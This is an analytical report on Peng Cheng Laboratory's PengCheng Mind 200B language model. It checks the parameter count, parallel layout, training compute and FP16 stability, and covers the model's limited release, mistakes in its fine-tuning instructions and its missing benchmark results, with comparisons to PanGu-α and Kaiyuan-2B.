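# PengCheng Mind: Peng Cheng Laboratory's 200-billion-parameter language model trained on Huawei Ascend chips

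## The laboratory, its computing cluster and the model

PengCheng Mind (鹏城·脑海, also written Pengcheng Naohai) is a Chinese large language model released in 2023 by Peng Cheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室), a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen. It comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 201.1 billion parameters, and this report covers the larger one. The laboratory trained it on Ascend processors from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, using MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building neural networks.

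The laboratory makes three claims that need checking. It says that the model has 201.1 billion parameters, and that all development and training ran on a domestic hardware and software platform that China fully controls. It also implies that the model is good by offering it as a base for universities and companies to build on, with Chinese as its main strength and some ability in English and other languages.

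A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where tokens are words or parts of words. Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. PengCheng Mind, like nearly all such models, is a Transformer, which is a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which developers run huge amounts of ordinary text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make each actual next token more probable. The algorithm maximises the sum over n of log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ), where the x's are the tokens of the text and θ is the parameters.

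All this takes a great deal of arithmetic, which developers count in FLOP, single operations on decimal numbers. They measure the work in a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory and Cloud Brain II

MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by a Berlin think tank that studies China, describes the laboratory as part of the country's national laboratory system and as a "new type of research and development institution", an official label for institutes that have more freedom over money and staff than the older state academies. labindex's *PCL*, a directory entry that cites no sources for its figures, dates the founding to March 2018 and estimates the annual budget at 10 to 12 billion yuan, or 1.4 to 1.7 billion dollars. The budget figure is a rough guess because there are no published accounts.

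The director, Gao Wen, is a computer scientist known for his work on video-compression standards who also holds a chair at Peking University, according to labindex's *Gao Wen (高文)*. He still held the post in August 2023 (Chai, 2023, *HKUST, Pengcheng Laboratory join hands for PhD programs*), shortly before the first PengCheng Mind files appeared. Several of the laboratory's leading language-model researchers also work at both institutions.

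Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei jointly developed the laboratory's main computing cluster, Cloud Brain II, and then formed a research team to analyse and optimise it, according to MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team*. In July 2026 the Cloud Brain project won a first-class national prize for scientific and technological progress. *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (熊, 2026), a Shenzhen newspaper report, names the laboratory as the lead institution and Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University as partners. The laboratory's report that Huawei's chips can train a very large model therefore comes from Huawei's partner, not an outside customer.

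The partners launched the first phase of Cloud Brain II at 100 petaflops and aimed to reach 1,000, according to CDRinfo's *Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory Plan to Build 1000 PFLOPS Cloud Brain*. In September 2020 the cluster moved into an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district. Tests were to begin that October, and four of Huawei's Atlas 900 clusters were to supply the full 1,000 petaflops, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020).

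The rating can be reproduced from the processor count. Gao's slide deck for a United Nations series on AI, *鹏城云脑开源生态与数据共享安全*, lists 4,096 AI processors and 2,048 ordinary ones. Each AI processor is an Ascend 910 with a peak of 256 teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop), so together they have a peak of about 1,049 petaflops. No real training run reaches this peak, and it applies only to 16-bit arithmetic, a coarse kind that suits neural networks. Shenzhen Daily set the cluster beside the international race for the first "exascale" computer, one with more than 1,000 petaflops, but the figures aren't comparable because supercomputers are usually ranked on 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more demanding.

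In the June 2021 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard networks, 1,024 of the cluster's processors trained the image classifier ResNet-50 in 0.65 minutes, by Gao's account, against 0.58 minutes for 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips. That is a respectable result, since the A100 has a higher peak speed (312 teraflops) and a gap of about this size was to be expected. But ResNet-50 is small enough to fit on a single chip, so the result has little bearing on whether thousands of chips can jointly hold a model of 200 billion parameters and keep working for months.

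The laboratory has since built a successor, Cloud Brain III, which topped the IO500 ranking of storage systems in June 2026, according to 人民网's *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (2026). PengCheng Mind appears to have been trained on the older cluster, Cloud Brain II, but this is inferred from two facts: the model's pages name the type of processor that cluster uses, and the laboratory had already used it for a model of the same size. The pages do not name the cluster itself, and place the training on "China Computing Net", a scheme for linking computing centres.

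### PanGu-α, the predecessor

That earlier model is PanGu-α, named after the giant who separates heaven and earth in Chinese myth. A team from the laboratory, Huawei and Peking University built it. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes three versions, with 2.6, 13.1 and 207.0 billion parameters. To the team's knowledge, the last of these was the largest Chinese language model up to then.

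Storing the model's 207 billion parameters takes about 750 gigabytes, and training takes several times more, but a single processor of the period had only 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore placed groups of layers on different servers and divided each layer among the processors within a server. MindSpore generated most of the necessary communication automatically. Training began on 2,048 Ascend 910 processors, half of the full cluster. After 130,000 steps, the team freed half of these processors for other experiments and ran another 130,000 steps on the remaining 1,024. *Pengcheng-PanGu*, a later summary (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022), reports that the method scales to 4,096 processors.

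The team collected nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. About 715 gigabytes came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 299 gigabytes from e-books. The small remainder came from news, encyclopedias and public datasets. The team removed web documents that had less than 60 per cent Chinese characters, fewer than 150 characters in total, or more than three matches with a hand-made list of 724 "sensitive words". It then filtered out spam and low-quality documents and removed near-duplicates. The remaining text came to about 250 billion tokens, according to *PanGu-α Introduction*, the laboratory's public page for the project.

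Zeng and colleagues plot on a graph how many of those tokens the 200-billion-parameter version was trained on, but they do not print the number. Their table lists each source's size in tokens, its share of the training mix and the number of passes over it. These figures should be enough to calculate the total, but they conflict. The e-book figures imply a run of about 104 billion tokens and the figures for public datasets about 920 billion, so at least some of the entries must be wrong. If the table is right about passes, the model was trained on less than one full pass of the web pages (0.85) and the e-books (0.41), which together hold four-fifths of the tokens. One complete pass over the whole corpus would have meant about 1.2 tokens per parameter, which is very little text for so large a network. PengCheng Mind's stated 1.5 trillion tokens come to about 7.5 per parameter.

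At the end of training, the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) was still falling for all three versions of PanGu-α, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that the models were "still under-trained". This helps explain PengCheng Mind, which is almost the same size as PanGu-α but was trained on much more text.

The published tests of PanGu-α mostly concern the small versions. The team compared its 2.6-billion-parameter version with CPM, a Chinese model of equal size from another group, on 16 Chinese tasks, including reading comprehension, filling gaps in sentences and classifying news. PanGu-α did better on 11 tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples and on 12 when it contained one. With several examples, the paper's text gives the number as 14, but its table shows 13, as does Gao. The 13-billion-parameter version beat the 2.6-billion one by about three points on average,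 but did worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On one such test, with several examples in the prompt, the larger version's accuracy was 46.2 per cent, compared with 51.2 for the smaller one.

The results for the largest version are a perplexity score and a collection of samples. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better; a value of 15 means that the predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 15 tokens. On held-out web text, the three versions scored 19.33, 17.69 and 15.59, from smallest to largest. Perplexity fell by only about a fifth with an almost 80-fold increase in parameters, but the smaller versions were trained on a different and much smaller selection of text, so size was not the only difference between them.

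The team judged roughly 90 per cent of the sample output acceptable to people in the model's best areas, such as classical poetry, summaries, dialogue and fiction, but did not describe how it arrived at that figure. It conceded that longer answers to questions contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. PCNL had not yet properly evaluated the 200B version. It said that running the model on the test tasks was slow and laborious, and promised results as soon as possible.

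The project page for PanGu-α links to the files of the 2.6B and 13B versions, but not to those of the 200B version. The 200B row of the download table has only a rough size, in terabytes, and a dash where the link should be. Yet Gao presented PanGu as the first model of its kind with code, model and training text all fully open, and the 2022 summary also describes the 200-billion-parameter model as fully open source. The page does carry a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, and a promise to release code and models "gradually", and the laboratory may have added the files later or shared them privately. On this evidence, though, "fully open source" was an overstatement for the one version that made PanGu-α famous, which is a reason for caution when the same laboratory uses similar words about PengCheng Mind.

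### Names and dates

PengCheng Mind is separate from Huawei's own Pangu models, and test results for one model do not carry over to another. The similar names have confused researchers. *Psy-LLM* (Lai, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on mental-health chatbots, credits PanGu to "Huawei's Pengcheng Laboratory", but the laboratory does not belong to Huawei. Huawei Cloud launched its Pangu Models 3.0 for industrial customers in July 2023 (TMTPost, *From Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent to SenseTime, Chinese Tech Giants Fuels AI Race*, 2023) and announced version 5.5 in June 2025 (Huawei Cloud, 2025). In October 2025 Huawei released the parameters of another Pangu model, which has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion at a time (昇腾社区, *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!*, 2025).

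The Chinese names of the laboratory's PanGu-α and PengCheng Mind models both begin with a word romanized as "Pengcheng", but the second character differs. PanGu-α is 鹏程·盘古α, where 鹏程 is the roc's long flight, a common image for a great future. PengCheng Mind is 鹏城·脑海, where 鹏城, "roc city", is a nickname for Shenzhen. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report*, by Luo, Sun and colleagues, uses the similar name PCMind for a much smaller model of 2 billion parameters that Tsinghua University and the laboratory built together.

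Peng Cheng Laboratory describes PengCheng Mind as based on PanGu-α. The two networks differ in depth, width and vocabulary, so the laboratory must have carried over mainly the design, the code and the experience of running the cluster, and cannot simply have continued training the old parameters.

A limited search found no launch announcement by the laboratory, so the release date has to be inferred from the model's pages on OpenI, a code-hosting platform that shows only how long ago each file was last changed. The laboratory's earlier technical page, which reports that training on 1 trillion tokens was complete and that more would follow, was seven months old in a copy from about mid-May 2024, which points to October 2023. An introductory page for both model sizes gives the same token count and dates from about the same time.

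The main model page reports 1.5 trillion tokens and invites applications to try an "advanced" version. A copy from about the end of April 2024 shows this text as five months old, so it dates from about the end of November 2023. The oldest program files alongside it date from about September. The instructions for further training refer to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from an earlier stage, with "500bTokens" in its file name.

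These are the dates when people edited the web pages, not when training reached each token count, so the machine's speed can't be calculated by dividing the half-trillion tokens between October and November by the weeks in between. The end date is also not known, since the laboratory described training as still in progress at 1.5 trillion tokens.

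## Checking the size and the training run

Peng Cheng Laboratory has published enough of PengCheng Mind's settings that its figures can be checked against one another. Its earlier technical page gives the shape of the network, its division among processors and the main training settings. Its main model page repeats the shape and adds commands for running the model and training it further. Neither page gives the number of processors used in pretraining, the number of steps, the total compute or the duration, so the figures below for these are calculations.

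### The parameter count

The table sets the model beside PanGu-α, as Zeng and colleagues describe it.

| Setting | PengCheng Mind 200B | PanGu-α 200B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated parameters | 201.1 billion | 207.0 billion |
| Layers | 104 | 64 |
| Width | 12,672 | 16,384 |
| Attention heads | 96 | 128 |
| Sequence length in training (tokens) | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 49,984 | 40,000 |

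The width, d, is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. The attention part of a layer contains four square tables of parameters, each d by d, which makes 4d². After attention comes a feed-forward network, which stretches each token's numbers to a greater inner width, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks them back. In PanGu-α the inner width is 4d, so the stretching and shrinking tables hold 4d² parameters each, and the whole layer has 12d². The laboratory does not give the inner width of PengCheng Mind. If it kept the factor of four, the layers hold

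12 × 104 × 12,672² ≈ 200.4 billion parameters.

The vocabulary adds a row of 12,672 parameters for each of its 49,984 tokens, about 0.63 billion in all, and small correction terms in the layers add roughly 0.02 billion. The total is 201.05 billion, which agrees with the stated 201.1 billion. The same method gives 206.8 billion for PanGu-α, whose stated size is 207.0 billion.

PanGu-α had an unusual "query layer" at the top of the stack, which used the position of the next token to help predict it. The laboratory doesn't say whether PengCheng Mind has one in addition to its 104 layers. An extra query layer would add 1.9 billion parameters, and the parameter counts would no longer match so closely, so the laboratory either dropped it or counts it among the 104 layers.

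This shows only that the description is consistent, since anyone could choose a model's shape and calculate its parameter count without training it. The division of work among processors is a better test of whether the training took place, because the saved files contain evidence of it.

### Dividing the model among processors

Like PanGu-α, PengCheng Mind was far too large for a single processor, and the laboratory combined three methods to spread the work.

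Model parallelism cuts up the tables inside each layer, so that several processors each do part of every multiplication. They have to exchange results within every layer and therefore need the fastest connections. PengCheng Mind's layers were cut four ways. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of processors a run of consecutive layers, and the groups pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. Here there are 18 stages, so 4 × 18 = 72 processors hold one complete copy of the model. Data parallelism makes further copies, 48 in this case. Each copy works on different text, and the copies then pool their gradients, the calculated directions in which to adjust the parameters, so that they all make the same update. Multiplying the three numbers gives

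48 × 4 × 18 = 3,456 processors.

The main model page independently supports this figure. It lists 3,456 shards, the files that make up a training checkpoint, and MindSpore labels each shard file with the number of one processor. The page's example of further training also follows the multiplication rule, with 18 pipeline stages, eight-way model parallelism and one copy of the model on 144 processors. PanGu-α follows it too, with 16 stages, eight-way model parallelism and 16 copies on the 2,048 processors that Zeng and colleagues report.

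If the cluster was Cloud Brain II, the run used about 84 per cent of its 4,096 AI processors. That is strong evidence for the scale of the run at the time of the checkpoint, but not for the whole run. The PanGu-α team halved the number of processors it used midway through training, and the laboratory does not say whether the number stayed the same for PengCheng Mind.

The settings also list "optimizer parallelism" of 16, which does not multiply the processor count. The training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Each processor holds about 2.8 billion parameters, so the averages alone would take up some 22 gigabytes at four bytes per number. An Ascend 910 has 32 gigabytes of memory in total, according to *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which describes training a 13-billion-parameter programming model on these processors. Ordinary data parallelism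 would store the same averages 48 times. Optimizer parallelism instead divides them among 16 of the processors that hold the same slice of the model, so each stores about 1.4 gigabytes. These processors are already in the total, so multiplying by 16 would count them again and give 55,296, more than 13 times the size of the cluster.

### Compute and duration

Each training step used a batch of 3,072 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 12.6 million tokens. At a constant batch size, 1.5 trillion tokens take about 119,000 steps.

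The standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and working out the gradients takes about four operations more. For PengCheng Mind this gives

6 × 201.1 billion × 1.5 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which would add about 5 per cent at most.

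At the peak speed of 256 teraflops per chip given in Gao's slides, 3,456 processors would finish the training run in 24 days. If 40 per cent of that speed went into the model's useful arithmetic, a share called the utilisation, the run would take 59 days. A limited search found neither the actual utilisation nor the actual duration.

Utilisation of 40 per cent is probably optimistic. The laboratory's command for further training switches on recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when they are needed for the gradients. If pretraining did this in every layer, the processors performed about eight operations for every six useful ones. Each of the 48 copies also handles 64 sequences per step, and some pipeline stages are idle at the start and end of each step. If the sequences go through one at a time, an 18-stage pipeline is idle for 17/(64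 + 17), or 21 per cent, of the time. Together, these losses would limit utilisation to about 59 per cent, even if the chips ran at peak speed whenever they were working and communication caused no delay. To reach 40 per cent overall, the chips would have to average about two-thirds of peak speed while working.

Published utilisation figures for Ascend chips are lower. After tuning their software, Zheng and colleagues processed 54.3 billion tokens a day on 1,536 processors, which works out at about 12.5 per cent utilisation. Their model was much smaller and used an earlier version of MindSpore, and larger models usually keep chips busier, so this figure is probably too low for PengCheng Mind. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 per cent for a later Huawei model on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

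| Utilisation | Basis | Days for 1.5 trillion tokens | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Theoretical peak | 24 | 2.0 million |
| 40% | Assumption | 59 | 4.9 million |
| 30% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* | 79 | 6.5 million |
| 12.5% | Zheng and colleagues | 190 | 16 million |

Even the slowest of these would fit the known dates if training began by about May 2023, but the training may have taken longer than any of them. Zheng and colleagues' run took two months, although they could have processed their 850 billion tokens in 35 days at their original speed, or in 16 at their tuned speed.

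### Text per parameter

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied how best to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text. They arrived at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which is known as the Chinchilla rule. PengCheng Mind had received 7.5 tokens per parameter by late November 2023. A network of its size needs about 4 trillion tokens under the rule, more than two and a half times what it had received by then.

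The same compute could instead have trained a model of about 123 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, this smaller model should predict text slightly better and use about 40 per cent less arithmetic for each token it generates. The loss in quality is probably modest, because results change slowly around the best split between parameters and tokens. On this reasoning, PengCheng Mind should perform at best like a well-trained model of about 120 billion parameters, so the headline figure of 200 billion overstates its likely performance. The estimate also assumes text of equal quality, which nobody outside the laboratory can check.

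The rule minimises the computation needed to train a model but ignores the computation needed to run it. Developers who expect many users now train smaller networks on far more text. *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, a later model trained on Ascend chips, has 74 billion parameters, uses 15 billion of them for each token and received 24 trillion tokens in pretraining, or about 324 per parameter. PengCheng Mind received far less text per parameter, although the laboratory described its training as unfinished and may have narrowed the gap.

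### Longer sequences and 16-bit arithmetic

PengCheng Mind processes sequences four times as long as those of PanGu-α. According to its settings, it uses rotary position encoding to account for word order in attention. This method groups the numbers that represent a token in attention into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. After the rotation, position affects the result only through the distance between the two tokens, so a phrase produces the same pattern wherever it appears in the text.

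Longer sequences also need more memory. Standard attention calculates a score for every pair of positions in each of the 96 heads, which run in parallel. For 4,096 tokens, that makes 1.6 billion scores per layer, or 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. Flash attention, another option in the command for further training, processes the scores in small blocks in the chip's fastest memory and keeps only running totals, so it never stores the full set. The flash attention code is among the repository's oldest files, so the laboratory probably used it in pretraining too.

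The same command makes the softmax run in 32-bit arithmetic. Softmax is the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. It uses exponentials, which grow quickly and can exceed the range of FP16, the processor's usual number format. FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and it rounds positive numbers below about 0.00000003 to zero. Luo and colleagues, a team that includes Peng Cheng Laboratory staff, state that FP16 is the only 16-bit format the Ascend 910A supports. Newer chips also offer bfloat16, which is less precise than FP16 but has the same range as 32-bit numbers.

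Training runs into both limits, because the activations (the values that pass through the network) can grow until they overflow, and many gradients are so small that they round to zero. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes the usual remedy, loss scaling. The program multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, which raises them into the range that FP16 can hold. Dynamic loss scaling raises the factor after a number of steps without an overflow and lowers it as soon as one occurs.

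This remedy can fail late in a long run. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, Luo and colleagues found that the largest activations passed 10,000 after a trillion tokens. The scaling factor then fell to prevent overflow, and many gradients dropped below the smallest number that FP16 can represent. The updates became inaccurate, and training sometimes failed. The team had to change its network's design to keep the activations small. PengCheng Mind's network was about 70 times larger and trained for half a trillion tokens beyond that point. Its published settings list only one precaution against overflow, the 32-bit softmax.

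Other developers had the same problem on other hardware. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that loss scaling alone was not enough to keep training stable above about 1.3 billion parameters. Before training *BLOOM* (2022), a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, its developers experimented with 104-billion-parameter models on Nvidia's V100 chips, but training became unstable and could not be recovered. They suspected FP16, and the instability stopped when they moved to newer chips and bfloat16.

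The laboratory describes PengCheng Mind's training as stable over long periods. If the run went as smoothly as that implies, it was a considerable feat of engineering. A smooth run is not implausible, because PanGu-α had already shown that a network of this size can learn on Ascend 910 processors, though on less text. Zheng and colleagues completed their run with FP16 parameters, dynamic loss scaling, and 32-bit arithmetic for softmax and normalisation, and their loss kept falling for the full two months.

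### Undisclosed parts of the run

The best evidence of stability would be a loss curve and a log of failures and restarts. A limited search found neither for PengCheng Mind. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues had published loss curves for PanGu-α, and Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) later included one without spikes.

A loss curve without a training log can mislead, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) shows for a model of 375 billion parameters. When the loss jumped, the model's developers usually went back to the latest checkpoint and discarded the training done since. In the first phase, they counted 83 spikes in the part of the run they kept and 184 in the parts they discarded, so a curve of the kept run would omit more than two-thirds of the spikes. At one difficult stretch, they resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back to an earlier one.

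PengCheng Mind's developers may also have intervened during training. The laboratory gives a range of 0.96 to 0.98 for β₂, the Adam parameter that controls how quickly one of the optimizer's running averages discounts old gradients. Developers normally keep this value fixed, and lowering it is a common response to instability. The range suggests that the value changed during the run, but the laboratory gives no reason.

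The data mixture is also unknown. The laboratory says it did its best to ensure that the training data complied with the rules, but it does not list the sources, their shares or the balance of Chinese and English. The PanGu-α corpus held only about 250 billion tokens, so training on 1.5 trillion required either a great deal of new text, which would have taught the model more, or about six passes over the old text.

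The search found no cost figure either. The run would have taken about 4.9 million processor hours at 40 per cent utilisation, or three times as many at the rate Zheng and colleagues achieved. Estimating the cost from those hours would require a price for time on a cluster that the laboratory helped to design and runs itself. Discarded work and trial runs would add to the total.

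## What was released and how well it performs

Peng Cheng Laboratory describes PengCheng Mind as open source, but it released the code more openly than the trained model. Anyone could read the repository on OpenI, which contains the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the code for training and running both sizes of the model. The repository also has a script for a 2.6-billion-parameter model. The script is probably left over from the older PanGu-α project, since PanGu-α has a version of that size and PengCheng Mind does not.

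Users had to fill in an application form to try the "advanced" version, which was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Peng Cheng Laboratory's main model page does not explain who qualifies or whether the form also covers the 7B version. It says the laboratory supplies the 200B parameters as 16 ready-made files, so successful applicants probably received the model itself and not just access to a hosted copy. It is unclear whether anyone could download those files without applying. The laboratory's earlier introductory page, written when the model had been trained on 1 trillion tokens, calls it open source and mentions no form. Either the laboratory restricted access in the autumn of 2023, or it called the model open source before releasing any parameters.

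The repository's file list contains no licence. Without one, copyright law normally lets only a program's owner copy, change or redistribute it, so a company building on the code would have needed permission. On the main page, the laboratory disclaims responsibility for data-security problems, "public opinion risks" and misuse of the model, but this disclaimer doesn't give users any rights.

Gao, the laboratory's director, has used a stricter standard of openness. In his slides, he rates language models on whether their developers have opened the training data, the algorithm, the model and a service for using it. In his ratings, OpenAI's GPT-3 passes only on the service, CPM only on the model, and PanGu on all four. By this standard, PengCheng Mind passes on the algorithm but fails on the data, because the laboratory published none of its training text. It earns partial credit at most for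 the model and the service, because access required approval. The main page also mentions opening "the whole process" of training, but the laboratory published much less than that.

The last sign of maintenance is a May 2024 listing on OpenI, which showed an update to the repository five days earlier. A limited search found nothing later. The public project appears dormant, though the laboratory may have continued the work privately.

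### Running the model

At two bytes per parameter, the model's 201.1 billion parameters take up about 402 gigabytes. Twelve Ascend 910 processors, with 32 gigabytes each, have only 384 gigabytes between them. The laboratory specifies 16 processors for inference, which means running the trained model to produce text. The inference command splits every layer across all the processors, so the model's 96 attention heads must divide evenly among them. The next number above 12 that divides 96 evenly is 16, so that is the smallest number of processors that works.

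Each processor then holds about 25 gigabytes of parameters. It also needs room for the keys and values, intermediate results that attention stores for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For the whole model these take

2 × 104 layers × 12,672 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 5.3 megabytes per token,

or about 21.6 gigabytes for a full sequence of 4,096 tokens. Shared among 16 processors, that is 1.35 gigabytes each. The model therefore fits, with room for a few long texts at a time but not for a busy public service.

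Ascend 910 servers usually hold eight processors, so a 16-way split spans two servers. The processors have to exchange results in each of the 104 layers for every token generated, and connections between servers are slower than those inside one. This probably makes the model slow. The 7B version needs only about 14 gigabytes for its parameters and runs on a single processor.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model by training it further on a chosen set of texts, takes 144 processors, or 18 servers. During pretraining, each copy of the model fit on 72 processors only because the 48 copies shared the storage of the optimizer's running averages. A user fine-tuning a single copy has to store all the averages on that copy's processors. At two bytes for each parameter, two for its gradient and eight for its two averages, 72 processors would need about 33.5 gigabytes each, slightly more than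 the chip has. With 144 processors, each needs 16.8 gigabytes, which leaves space for the activations.

The laboratory lists only one supported platform, which combines Ascend 910 processors, MindSpore and EulerOS, Huawei's version of Linux. Users with Nvidia hardware would have had to rewrite the program and convert the parameters themselves. This restriction fits the laboratory's stated aims of making the 200B model a "seed application" for China Computing Net and helping domestic hardware and software develop. It also means that few universities outside that network could have examined the model, even if they had the files.

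### Mistakes in the fine-tuning instructions

Before fine-tuning, a user has to convert the 3,456 training shards into 144 new ones, which split each layer eight ways instead of the four used in pretraining. MindSpore records each layout in "strategy files". The conversion program compares the two layouts to find which old shards contain the pieces of each new shard, then loads, joins and recuts those old shards. It makes one new shard at a time to save memory.

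The laboratory's sample script for this conversion contains an error. Its first step reads the training layout and its second should read the fine-tuning layout, but both steps name the same input folder and the same output file. A user who followed the example as written would ask MindSpore to convert the training layout into itself, and the result would probably be useless. Each of the 18 pipeline stages had 192 processors in training, and MindSpore normally numbers processors stage by stage, so all 144 output files would come from the first stage and contain only about six of the 104 layers. The comment above the second step describes the right files, and an experienced user would probably notice the mistake.

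The sample command for fine-tuning has two more problems. It calls `train.py`, but the repository's top folder contains only `train_7B.py` and `train_200B.py`. It also loads the 500-billion-token checkpoint, although the same page announces a model trained on three times as much text. The file name in the inference command has no token count, so users could not tell from the instructions which stage of training the supplied model came from.

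All these problems are easy to fix, but the laboratory left the page unchanged for about five months while it edited other files in the repository. This suggests that few outsiders had tried to fine-tune the 200B model and reported the problems.

### The missing test results

Peng Cheng Laboratory's model pages give no benchmark scores for either size of PengCheng Mind. Searches for results on the Chinese tests and evaluation platforms C-Eval, CMMLU, SuperCLUE, FlagEval and OpenCompass also found none.

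C-Eval would have been the obvious test for a model whose main strength is supposed to be Chinese. Huang, Bai and colleagues introduced it in *C-Eval* (2023) as a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning in a Chinese context. According to LLM Stats' score-tracking page, *C-Eval*, it has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, at four levels from middle school to professional exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right. To test a model that has only been pretrained, an evaluator typically puts five solved questions in the prompt, adds a new one and checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability.

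In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 averaged 68.7 per cent with five solved examples and ChatGPT 54.4. GPT-4 was the only model they tested that scored above 60. A score in the high fifties would have put PengCheng Mind among the stronger models of its year, while one in the forties would have suggested that its size had brought little benefit. Scores have since risen considerably, and the leading model on LLM Stats, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, scores 93.3 per cent.

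Even a good C-Eval score would not have shown how well the model writes, converses or follows instructions. The laboratory's pages don't mention training it to follow instructions, and without that training it would tend to continue a user's text instead of answering. Exam questions can also leak into training text, which is a particular concern when nobody outside the laboratory can inspect that text.

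A lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the missing score. Running all of C-Eval would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter per token and 1,000 tokens per question. Sixteen processors running at a tenth of their peak speed could do that in about four hours. The software may have been as awkward to use as it was for the PanGu-α team in 2021, but a laboratory that could run 3,456 processors for weeks could have run this test. It may have done so and not published the result.

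PengCheng Mind is hard for outsiders to evaluate because using it requires either applying for access or running it on 16 Ascend processors. In January 2024, *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, a study by Jiang, Li and Miao from the University of Hong Kong's business school, ranked 14 leading models on Chinese tasks. It combined human ratings of the models' language and safety with accuracy on subject exams, and it tested every model through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts to a hosted model. Testers who work this way can't easily include PengCheng Mind, so its absence from public rankings is weak evidence about its quality.

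The model's size cannot fill the gap either, because parameter count and performance are only loosely connected. Luo and colleagues tested a range of small models on C-Eval. Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B scored 71.29 per cent, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with twice as many parameters, scored 45.67. The amount and choice of training text explain much of such differences, and a developer can also train on text that resembles the exam. Qwen2-1.5B even scored higher than GPT-4 did in 2023, but few people would conclude that it was the more capable model.

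PanGu-α's results also can't stand in for PengCheng Mind's, because they come mostly from versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters and from older tests. The only measurement of PanGu-α's 200B version is perplexity on web text. Even if the laboratory published the same figure for PengCheng Mind, the two would not be directly comparable, because perplexity is averaged per token and the models split the same text into different tokens. PengCheng Mind probably predicts Chinese text better than PanGu-α did because it was trained for longer, but only testing could show how much better and whether the improvement made it useful.

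### PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B

In December 2025 Luo and colleagues released PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B, a small model from Tsinghua University and the laboratory that is much more open than PengCheng Mind. The team published its parameters, training data and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with a detailed report and test scores. The name Kaiyuan (开元) sounds the same as the Chinese for "open source" (开源). They trained the model on 2.2 trillion tokens using Ascend 910A processors, the same type used for PengCheng Mind.

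The table compares some of its scores (in per cent) with those Luo and colleagues report for two models of similar size, Google's Gemma2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B.

| Test | Kaiyuan-2B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 46.30 | 41.35 | 66.70 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 49.25 | 39.63 | 66.55 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 51.33 | 23.90 | 75.44 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.68 | 17.70 | 52.44 |

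Kaiyuan-2B outperforms Gemma2-2B, which Google trained on a similar amount of text, but performs much worse than Qwen3-1.7B. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to the Qwen models' far larger training sets, of up to 36 trillion tokens.

The arithmetic score needs a caveat because the model was trained on similar material. The team disclosed that the training mix includes a small collection drawn from benchmark datasets, including GSM8K and MMLU, an English exam on which the model scored 53.90. The team repeated this collection 10 times in the fourth of five training phases and 30 times in the last. It does not specify whether the collection was limited to the questions set aside for training. The C-Eval, CMMLU and HumanEval scores are more informative because the collection does not include those benchmarks.

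Kaiyuan-2B has some connection to the 2023 model beyond its name. Its model card, thu-pacman's *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B*, describes training software built on MindFormers, a toolkit for MindSpore. Two of the laboratory's researchers on Kaiyuan-2B, Hui Wang and Hengtao Tao, had also worked on PanGu-α. The user "taoht", who posted PengCheng Mind's earlier technical page, may well be Tao.

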